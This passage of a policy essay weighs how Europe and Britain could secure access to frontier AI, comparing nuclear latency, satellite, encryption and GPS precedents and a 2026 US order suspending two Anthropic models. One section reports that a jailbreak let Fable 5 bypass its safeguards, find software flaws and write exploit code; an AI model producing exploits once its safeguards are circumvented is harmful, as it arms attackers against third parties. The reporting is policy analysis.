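Latency is less reliable against an enemy, who may win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to keep it from getting a bomb. The Korea Economic Institute treats the recent American and Israeli war on Iran as evidence against the strategy, because Iran's progress toward a bomb invited an attack while it still had no bomb to deter one.

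Statistical studies disagree on whether latency deters. Fuhrmann, in *Influence Without Arms*, finds that it strengthens deterrence and brings influence but also triggers conflict and arms races. Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, concludes that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann answers that earlier studies did not separate the conditions in which latency works from those in which it fails. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of his findings, reports that states with restrained programmes tend to gain, while those actively seeking weapons meet entrenched opposition. That would explain how latency could help Japan and hurt Iran, though one war is too little evidence to settle the question.

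### The proposal for "AI latency"

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, apply the idea to AI and give Japan as the clearest nuclear example. They published the article in May, a month before Washington's export-control order. They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, but that a Europe which only bought and used foreign AI would have no fallback in a crisis. They therefore want it to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly. Their plan has five parts:

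- A permanent laboratory would repeatedly adapt the best open-weight models, by training them further on new data or distilling them into smaller ones. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme has done this with models including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
- Governments would share specialised data and enough computing power on their own soil to train a serious model from scratch.
- Europe would develop staff who know every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety testing.
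- Public bodies would buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers.
- The participants would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and would then expand production or build a large general-purpose model.

Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a coalition of willing countries, because they expect a Europe-wide agreement to take too long. Each member would need a national organisation with the right skills. They suggest Mistral for France, the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, and for Britain an enlarged version of the AI Security Institute or the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

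Agreeing on a trigger is the hardest part. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence. Their possible thresholds include sudden export restrictions and the loss of a model that critical services use. The June order would have met the first threshold, yet Washington lifted it within weeks. A coalition that reacted at once would have started an expensive training programme for a crisis that was nearly over, but waiting would have lost time if the ban had lasted. Copying Article 5 would not settle this, since it leaves each ally to decide what action is necessary. It would make more sense to move essential services to stored models immediately and start a large training run only if the interruption continued.

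Ward-Jackson and McBride also claim that AI latency would be a deterrent. Japan's latency might deter an attack because Japan could build a bomb and retaliate. Europe's would make a cut-off less damaging, and so less useful as a threat. This would be true even if Washington did not fear a European model, although it might have reasons to. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a follower that published models four months behind the frontier would soon give terrorists and hostile states dangerous capabilities, and would undercut American companies. A promise not to publish might therefore help Europe in negotiations, but Ward-Jackson and McBride do not suggest threatening to publish.

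Two months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) had proposed this sort of laboratory for Britain. The UK Open-Source AI Lab would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, with a small permanent staff and temporary fellowships for outside developers, though the paper gives no budget. The lab would adapt open models for health and science, build tools that government departments could share, prepare valuable British data, and help maintain the open-source software on which other systems depend.

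Ward-Jackson works at the institute, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements. The British laboratory is also mainly an economic project, and its tasks do not include training a large model from scratch. It would give Britain people who could keep an adapted model running in a crisis, but not the means to replace that model with a much better one.

### Leicht's objection to followers

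Leicht argues that "fast-followers" cannot copy the frontier if it is closed and are not worth their cost if it stays open. The same dilemma applies to these plans. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his views, reports that he expects the present gap of about four months to grow as access tightens. A crisis programme would therefore begin just when catching up became harder.

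AI latency is less exposed to this than a company that depends on copying American models, because Ward-Jackson and McBride want to distil open-weight models, which a laboratory could still use after a cut-off. But the developers of those models also learn from closed frontier models, and they may stop publishing their own. Kilo, which sells AI coding tools, notes in its post *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* that Meta replaced Llama with the closed Muse Spark in April 2026 and that Alibaba offered Qwen 3.7 Max only as a hosted service. SEA-LION had used both companies' open models. However, the Hindustan Times reported in August that Meta had released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

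The most widely used open-weight models are now Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. China could not recall a copy that Europe had already downloaded, but Europe would still depend on China for new versions and would have to test for itself whether the model was safe to use.

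Supporters of latency can also reply that an essential service needs only an adequate model to keep running, not the best one. A model that can sort letters for a tax office in March can still do so in September, even if an American company has released a much better one. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of a scientist organising astrophysics data, who needs an efficient model trained on that data more than a superintelligent one. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, expected that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 could do most of his coding tasks if he guided and checked it more. That is one user's impression, but coding is demanding work.

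Leicht accepts much of this reply. He thinks followers are useful where a frontier model isn't needed, or where a customer wants to train a model on data it cannot share, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. He objects to treating them as the answer to a geopolitical emergency. He is right about cyber defence and some military uses, where a country needs a model as good as its opponent's. The ability to build a model quickly cannot provide that, though it can keep most public services running.

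Having an alternative can lower the price of imports. The other half of the dilemma, that importing is cheaper when access is open, leaves this out. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that middle powers pool money and talent in an open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive, which could benefit even customers who never use that model.

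In his later reply to Leicht, the blog post *The Future's Not Set*, Ward-Jackson suggests that middle powers first combine their hold over chip-making machines, memory chips, energy and other inputs to negotiate access to American models. He admits that ASML's monopoly gave Europe almost no leverage by itself, because Washington could retaliate over security, finance or trade. If the negotiations failed, the same coalition could go on to build a model. The post does not mention latency, and its plan relies on what the allies already sell rather than on the prospect of building something, which has sometimes given countries with nuclear latency bargaining power.

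### Hours to lose access, months to replace it

A supplier can end hosted access within hours. How long a replacement takes depends on what a government already has. Suppose it has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a working data centre. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches roughly 40 per cent of that in practice. Training a model with as much computing as GPT-4 needed, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would take:

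2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or 61 days

Methods have improved since 2023, so the result should be better than GPT-4. A run ten times larger would take 20 months on the same chips. Preparing data, doing trial runs and training the model for specific tasks would add time, especially if the staff had never worked together.

A government without the chips would have to buy them, find a building and connect it to enough power. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the energy crisis of 2022, which suggests how fast a determined government can build. He proposes taking over public supercomputers and renting other machines in the meantime. His much larger project would need about 3,000 technical staff and 150 senior researchers, many of them from American companies. He thinks hiring from those companies will become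 less useful as they share less information internally.

| Event | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ends hosted access | Hours | The June 2026 shutdown |
| An office switches to a stored model | Perhaps days | Assumes spare chips and earlier practice |
| 10,000 existing chips complete a GPT-4-sized run | About two months | The calculation above |
| A government builds emergency infrastructure | Ten months | German gas terminals |
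| A new project deploys a frontier model | About two years | Leicht's estimate |
| Japan assembles a uranium bomb | Six months to a year | Hecker's estimate |

A government therefore has to do most of the preparation before the crisis. Brookings warns that long development times make delay especially dangerous for middle powers. Chips are the most urgent purchase, because a government that has just lost access to American models may not be able to buy American chips either.

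Japan might need as long to build a bomb as Europe would need to train a useful model, but the delay would hurt Europe sooner. If the United States withdrew its nuclear guarantee, nothing in Japan would stop working that day, and the danger would come only if an enemy took advantage. A hospital that lost access to the hosted AI it relied on would have a problem immediately. A country that plans to build its own model if it loses access therefore also needs a working model in storage to use in the meantime.

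A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so it is easy to store on a single disk. Running it is harder because an H100 GPU has only 80 gigabytes of memory. The model would need at least 13 of them just to fit in memory, and many more to serve a whole health system.

With those chips and trained staff, a stored model could continue to draft letters, summarise records, translate and write ordinary software. Staff could give it recent documents to supplement what it learned in training. It would lack the abilities of newer models and might not recognise new methods of attack. Software designed for another model might need changes, and a hospital would have to test the replacement before trusting it with patients. The hospital could do much of that testing in advance, which is why practice in switching suppliers matters.

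A crisis programme would also compete with essential services for chips. If the government in the example used half of its 10,000 chips to run the stored model, training a new one would take four months instead of two.

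## The case against the nuclear comparison

Latent capability, dual-key control and shared uranium plants all come from nuclear history, which some scholars think is the wrong place to look for advice about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no essential ingredient that governments can lock up as they do plutonium, and its value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make several of the same points in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and add that companies build nearly all the leading models.

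Both articles argue against an "IAEA for AI" and similar schemes to stop the technology spreading, and neither discusses British missiles or the French bomb. A strong objection to an inspection agency may weaken a comparison between alliances only slightly. The relevant question about each difference between nuclear weapons and AI is therefore what it would change for an ally deciding whether to own AI or borrow it.

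### Companies own the models

The US government owned every American bomb, and no firm stood to gain by selling one to Britain. Several AI developers, by contrast, compete for foreign customers. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. An ally that dislikes one developer's terms can go to another, an option Macmillan did not have when McNamara cancelled Skybolt.

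But governments can still control technology that private companies own. According to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes in June 2026 to respond to the order barring foreign nationals from its newest models. The Spectator Australia's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) compares such models to fighter jets, which private companies make but cannot sell to whomever they like. The Polaris and Trident nuclear missiles are a closer example, because Lockheed, a private company, built them and Britain still needed the US government's agreement to buy them.

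Private ownership can leave an ally needing permission from both the company and its government. Anthropic had already decided to keep Mythos from most customers when the White House stopped it from adding more. On the other hand, a company that is losing sales will argue for its customers, which no company had a reason to do for Britain in 1946. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis on how the United States has governed strategic technologies, describes a similar case from 1993, when American aerospace companies lobbied after new sanctions on China halted their contracts with Chinese launch services. The Clinton administration granted exemptions within five months and lifted the sanctions the next year.

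### Copies cost almost nothing

Several British physicists came home from Los Alamos knowing how to design a plutonium bomb, but Britain still had to build reactors and a separation plant to make the plutonium before it could test one in 1952. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied. The technology blog TechnoLlama points out that a government cannot apply export controls to something a developer has already released publicly. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. An ally can therefore download a released model and own a copy without a national programme, a treaty or anyone's consent, which no ally could do with nuclear weapons.

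The model file is of little use without chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero, who put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at more than two-thirds, count this as the one important similarity with nuclear weapons, since both depend on scarce physical inputs. Horowitz and Kahn disagree, citing reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. They also expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and note that better methods can partly make up for having fewer chips. They are probably right in the long run, but an ally has to plan for the next few years, when it will struggle to find substitutes.

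Chips also affect how well a given model works. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a 2024 advance that lets models spend more time reasoning before they reply. A model may fail a task with little computing power but succeed with a lot. Two countries with identical model weights may therefore have unequal capabilities, whereas two identical bombs explode with the same force whoever owns them. The paper leaves open whether computing power will become a decisive national resource.

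### A model is worth nothing unused

A nuclear weapon can deter without being fired, whereas an AI model benefits its owner only when it is used. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that weapons remain the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics. They expect the most common uses of AI, by contrast, to be commercial or in support of armed forces. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, urges countries such as Britain and Canada to use AI in farming, shipbuilding and health care instead of trying to build the largest models. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing armed forces that cannot put AI to use to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

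France's Mirage bombers could deter an attack without French citizens doing anything, but a government that builds an AI model has wasted its money if it cannot get its hospitals to use it. A country also becomes more dependent on a foreign model with each new use, because it has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it, whereas Britain does not become more dependent on American missiles each time a submarine goes on patrol.

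Defenders of the comparison can point to civil nuclear power, where allies traded reactors and fuel for everyday use. Klyman and Piliero count American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. They think such deals are possible because there is a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work. AI has no such line, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

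Critics of the comparison exaggerate how clear the line is between civil and military nuclear technology. They write that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, yet Japan reprocesses fuel for its power stations and keeps enough plutonium at home for more than a thousand bombs. They are right, though, that AI has no such line. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a supplier that wants customers to use a model only for peaceful purposes has to monitor what they ask it, which is easiest if the model stays on the supplier's own computers. This is awkward for allies because it gives suppliers a reason to offer only hosted access.

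A developer could instead build limits into the model, but users may get around them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards meant to make a model of Mythos's class safe to sell. TechnoLlama reports that Washington issued its order three days later because it suspected someone had found a way past the safeguards.

### No test in the desert

Britain and France each announced themselves as nuclear powers with an explosion, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses such explosions to define a nuclear-weapon state. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent dividing line, because its usefulness varies with its performance.

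Even officials who follow the subject get contradictory accounts of what AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". An ally can't use one demonstration of AI to prove that it deserves better treatment, as Britain more or less did with nuclear weapons. It may also struggle to tell whether its supplier has sold it the best model or the second best.

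Nuclear capability, like AI capability, came by degrees, and allies bargained at each stage. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the bomb was more of an all-or-nothing matter, writing that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has monumental implications for international politics. But Britain's first test impressed Washington for only four weeks, until the Americans exploded a hydrogen bomb. France had no aircraft in service to carry its bombs until four years after its first test, and no missile submarine on patrol for another eight.

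AI might also have a threshold. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, although they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Pruet and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, by 2030, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, while submarines now under construction would still have decades of service left. This would matter to Britain and France, because Britain keeps its whole nuclear force at sea and France keeps most of its own there. If an enemy could find their submarines, an agreement about missiles would not protect them.

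### Satellites and a prediction from 2019

Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from the bodies that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements on how states behave at sea and in space. These may be good models for making AI safe or restraining rivals, but they have little bearing on whether an ally should own a technology or borrow it. Commercial satellites, encryption and satellite navigation are more relevant to that choice.

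Leung looked for past technologies that resembled AI in economic value, importance to security and range of uses. She rated nuclear technology high on value and security but low on range of uses, so she left it out and studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The ratings are her own judgement. Her low security rating for microprocessors looks wrong in hindsight, because the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China three years later.

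Leung's main prediction has held up better. In 2019, she expected AI companies to face more and more "legislative restrictions imposed on them by the state", particularly export controls, although many people then thought the companies were too powerful to regulate. Key recalled the prediction after the June order, when Leung was the British Prime Minister's AI adviser.

The satellite case shows how controls aimed at an adversary can hurt allies. In 1996 the Clinton administration made it easier to export commercial satellites. Two years later, reports emerged that the American companies Loral and Hughes had shared findings with China about why a Chinese rocket had exploded. Congress responded by requiring the government to treat communications satellites as munitions, whatever their purpose or buyer. The rules delayed shipments of even harmless parts such as screws. Telesat Canada decided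 in 2003 to buy from a French company rather than risk licensing trouble with its longstanding American partners, and Germany's DaimlerChrysler Aerospace decided to drop its American subcontractors.

Leung links the new rules to a fall in the American share of the world market for satellite components, from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. Congress did not act until late 1998, so other causes must explain much of that fall. The dates fit better for satellites as a whole, where the American share dropped from 65 per cent in 1997–99 to 40 per cent in 2001–02. Telesat's decision is stronger evidence than either figure, because it connects a lost sale directly to the licences.

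Nuclear history offers few examples of buyers switching suppliers, since an ally that could not get a bomb from the United States could not buy one from France either. Satellite buyers could switch, and American firms lost business because of their government's caution. AI customers can also switch, to the extent that someone outside the United States sells a comparable model. They already have a choice for ordinary tasks, but for the most advanced models the alternative would probably be Chinese.

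### Encryption, or selling allies a weaker version

In the 1990s American law also treated strong encryption as a munition. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States, but most foreign customers, including those in allied countries, could get only 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days. An AI developer can likewise sell its best model at home and a weaker one abroad.

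Programmers in other countries could write strong encryption themselves, and the US government lifted most of the controls in 2000. Leung concludes that the state had implicitly accepted that its efforts were futile. By 2003 the government had approved the Advanced Encryption Standard, which two Belgians designed, for its own classified information. However, a few people without special equipment can write good encryption but can't train a frontier model. The failure of these controls is therefore a better guide to the future of open-weight models than to that of hosted ones.

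A supplier can also use its product to spy on the buyer. The Spectator Australia mentions Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970. Its customers included several NATO members, whose messages the Americans could then read. Leung describes the later Prism programme, through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from American internet companies. The government reportedly threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day if it did not take part. Britain reveals few secrets by carrying an American missile, but a ministry that sends its papers to a hosted model may reveal many, even if the supplier never interrupts the service.

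### GPS and Galileo

The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone may use for free. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) describes 28 satellites with economic, scientific and military uses, so GPS, like AI, has both civilian and military value. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less precise than the military one, a practice called selective availability.

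Europe decided to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004) traces the plan to a strategy paper of January 1998. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo, Europe would become a vassal of the United States. French politicians and Mistral's Arthur Mensch now use the word "vassal" about AI.

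The plan for Galileo seems to have improved the terms on which the United States offered GPS long before Galileo worked. In May 2000, before Europe had launched any Galileo satellites, the White House ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, well ahead of schedule. The Washington think tank CSIS attributes the decision partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo, because American officials feared that degrading the signal gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature, which made the new policy harder to reverse.

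Washington and the European Union also negotiated, and they signed an agreement in June 2004. The State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (January 2004) had referred to "independent, cooperative systems". The US Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* lists binding commitments not to discriminate in trade and to consult before requiring anyone to use a particular civil system. The Technology Prosperity Deal gave Britain no commitments as firm as these.

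Europe made a concession to get these terms. *EU-US strike sat-navigation deal* (Amos, 2004) reported that the agreement arranged Galileo's frequencies so that signals could be jammed in war zones. Europe would own the system outright but had accepted a design that made it easier to block. Europe also relied on American technology, without which Galileo would have arrived much later, according to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007). This puts Galileo in the same position as the French nuclear force.

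AIN expected Galileo to enter service by the end of that decade, but the system offered its first services in December 2016, almost 19 years after the Commission's strategy paper. The delay did little harm because GPS kept working, and ordinary phones now use both systems. An ally might similarly use American AI while slowly building its own. But an additional GPS user costs the United States nothing, so it never had to ration the signal, whereas AI suppliers may have to ration computing power.

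### What carries over between allies

The American government behaved in similar ways over bombs, satellites and navigation signals, though the technologies have little in common. It gave Britain weapon designs once Britain had made progress alone, and it improved GPS once Europe planned a rival. It refused to license computers for the French weapons laboratories, which helped persuade France to start a national computer industry, and its satellite rules led a Canadian company to buy from a French one. This suggests that the bargaining depends more on the relationship between supplier and ally than on the properties of the technology. The evidence is limited because the supplier is the same in every case. Encryption also fits the pattern less well, since Washington relaxed its encryption controls mainly because they had failed.

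American rules written with others in mind have also repeatedly hurt allies. The McMahon Act of 1946 shut Britain out, although most members of Congress did not know of its claim to a share. The satellite rules of 1998 responded to fears about China and drove a Canadian company away from its usual suppliers. The order of June 2026 dealt with a suspected flaw in a model's safeguards and made no exception for allies. Key thinks this order may mark a change for Britain, from a dependence that ties it to American contracts, as with Trident, to one in which it could lose access to a technology altogether, as it did in 1946.

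Other parts of the nuclear comparison depend on features specific to bombs and do not carry over to AI. De Gaulle's reason for being content with a small arsenal does not help determine how good a hospital's model has to be or how soon it will be out of date. Nuclear history also does not show how much a file that anyone can copy is worth. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares AI with seven other things, including nuclear fission, argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governance. An ally can still use the nuclear record to judge what a supplier will ask for and how far to trust its promises, but it needs other evidence to judge what the technology is worth.

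## Can an ally rely on continued supply?

The American order against Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what happens to allies' access to frontier AI when Washington sees a threat to its own security. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

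Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners to use in defending computer systems.

### Why the government acted

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

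Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade them. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. But a source close to the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Even by the government's account, the argument lasted about a day.

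Officials gave more than one reason for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

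A fear of foreign spies would explain a ban on foreigners, but if the government's own networks were not ready, an American criminal with a jailbroken model would be dangerous too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could obey only by shutting the model down. The remark to Axios supports this, as does City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models while officials assessed them.

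Anthropic disputes that the danger was great. It later found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the order withheld from attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had promoted the same technology as exceptionally dangerous. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), doubts that both descriptions can be the whole truth.

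The government and the company were already quarrelling. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. The Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but even the possibility that a quarrel between an American company and its government contributed to it is worrying for an ally.

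### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Commerce can send one without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

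American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether someone who types a request and reads the reply has received any technology. The model's weights and source code stay on Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

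Commerce could answer that foreign developers can use a model's replies to train their own, so access gives them part of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. Even so, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, although the order applied to every foreigner.

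Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible for at least part of what the order covered. Weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. Some of a model's answers might also be covered if they contained information needed to build a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend, and he thinks the case for it would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were really inadequate. He also notes that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use by foreigners. Its supporters evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

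Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* calls the Fable order the compulsory system that the executive order had disclaimed. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the Fable order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later with the legal question still open.

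### What allies asked for and what ended the ban

Britain lobbied for an exemption and had a better claim than most, because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. According to City AM, a source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, and American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to everyone. Key concluded that there was "no exception for best friends", and DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) confirms that Washington rejected the request.

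The MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. But Key judged the disruption small, because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. The European Commission warned Washington not to discriminate against partners over a shared security problem. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Axios after the ban that the EU wanted access to Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked at the G7 summit for broad access to American models.

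The dispute ended when Anthropic reached an understanding with its own government. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, computing power for the tests and prompt warnings about jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's account does not mention a request from any ally as a reason for the settlement.

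Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, but only for a group of American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

### Restrictions and assurances since June

OpenAI had a similar experience with less publicity. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June and released it in stages. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use new frontier models, which developers had previously decided themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the report, along with a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private companies'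 releases. A request can have much the same effect as an order when a company has just seen what happened to a competitor that refused.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first Anthropic model the British institute had not been given to test before release. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but nobody had confirmed it. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a *Financial Times* report, reports that only vetted American organisations received the model at first, and that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the best models would mean for Britain.

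The British suspicion became more plausible later that month. The White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost its role altogether. But it now seemed likely to get new models only after Washington had seen them.

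American firms were also uncertain about their access to the most advanced models. The government's "trusted partner" programme lets members use these models before their public release, but the criteria for joining were unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. If the conditions for allies were equally unclear, an ally could not be sure how to meet them.

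In November, Commerce issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop restricted users from renting chips in another country that they could not buy. The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also imposes duties on foreign companies that already own the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm notes that Commerce used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. In both June and November, the government claimed more authority over remote use than it had before.

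The rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so some of them face immediate disruption. Commerce released the rule on 15 November, the day all three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with the United States, so even partners that join an American-led agreement can face new American controls.

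The latest US assurances do not cover continued supply to allies. On 3 December, White House officials met the companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for appointing auditors, reviewing compliance and setting internal controls. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern the safety of the companies' models and include no promise to foreign customers.

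### Four interruptions compared

| Case | What the United States stopped | How fast | Were allies the target? | What the ally still had | How supply resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon Act, 1946 | Sharing atomic information with Britain | Over months | No; most of Congress did not know of Britain's claim | Scientists from the wartime project, and uranium ore | In part in 1948; weapon designs from 1958 |
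| Skybolt, 1962 | A missile still in development | Before delivery | Apparently not; the missile was costly and did badly in tests | Its bombers and its own bombs | Kennedy offered Polaris within weeks; patrols began in 1968 |
| Computers for French weapons laboratories, 1960s | Export licences for large machines | At each application | Yes, the French nuclear programme | Computers it already owned | For civil use, by an exchange of letters; officials still blocked a sale for weapons work in 1975 |
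| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Use of two hosted models | The same evening | All foreigners on paper, perhaps the models themselves in practice | Older models and those of other developers | Fable 5 after 19 days; Mythos 5 for American organisations first |

In the three Cold War cases, the United States withheld something the ally wanted next, but the British bombers and French computers already in use kept working. The June order was able to switch off a product people were already using because every request to a hosted model needs the supplier's computers.

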